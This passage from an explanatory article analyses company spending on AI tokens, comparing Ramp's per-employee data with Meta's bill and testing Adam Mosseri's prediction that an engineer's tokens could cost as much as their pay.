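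Anthropic's growth could also reverse faster than a conventional software company's. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many Anthropic customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

### Why Meta is a poor guide to other companies

Most companies spend very little on AI. The median company in Ramp's data spent $11.95 per employee in July 2026, The Free Press Journal reports. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times as much.

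These figures are monthly, while SemiAnalysis gives Ramp's figures by the year. Multiplied by 12, the monthly figures come to $88,800 and $143, close to SemiAnalysis's almost $90,000 for the 99th percentile and $136 for the median. The top group's $7,400 a month is easy to confuse with the roughly $7,300 a year that SemiAnalysis gives for the 90th percentile. The newer figure of $15 for the median company in September also makes sense only as a monthly amount.

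The spending data come from Ramp's customers, though the Free Press Journal describes them as US businesses. Huang and colleagues say these customers are generally more enthusiastic about technology than other companies. They estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well under $100 per employee a year.

The top 1% may not be a good guide to employee use either. Huang and colleagues write that much of the demand comes from startups whose products run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A startup with 20 employees that spent $7,400 per head would have a monthly bill of $148,000, but most of those tokens might serve its customers. The per-head figure would then overstate how much its staff use AI.

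Meta's estimated bill for the dashboard month was about $750 per employee, 63 times Ramp's July median. A company of the same size at the median would have spent about $1 million. Meta employs thousands of programmers, and it rewarded them for using AI. It can also move them to its own models, which hardly any other customer can do.

Meta also has unusual reasons for changing suppliers. Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI product, told some employees that using only Meta's own coding tools or OpenAI's could lower Anthropic's revenue before Anthropic's stock market listing, according to the Times. A forecast based on users, tasks and prices would not predict a decision made for that reason.

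A company of 1,000 people at Ramp's July median would spend about $12,000 a month. Even a tenfold forecasting error would cost less than the pay of five employees at the assumed $25,000 each. The company would do better to watch for its first few heavy users than to copy Meta's controls.

### Could tokens cost as much as an engineer?

In a podcast interview in July 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that in a year or two a strong engineer's tokens might cost as much as their pay, and that Meta might then need caps. He also expected prices to fall in the long run as AI companies competed for customers. Both predictions could hold if engineers' token use grows faster than prices fall.

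At the late-2026 blended price of about $0.50 per million tokens for Opus 5.5, an engineer would have to use 50 billion tokens a month to spend the assumed $25,000. That is 58 times the spring average for Meta's employees, so an average user would need to increase their use nearly eightfold each year for two years. Someone who already used ten times the average would need only a sixfold increase over the same two years. Mosseri's prediction is therefore plausible for heavy users but would require extraordinary growth from everyone else.

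Mosseri would give larger budgets to engineers the company trusts to produce more value than their tokens cost. He compares tokens to computing power, data labeling and hiring, which he already has to divide among teams. A forecast based on this approach would start with the engineers likely to get large budgets and estimate each one's use separately, because a company-wide average would not predict their use well.
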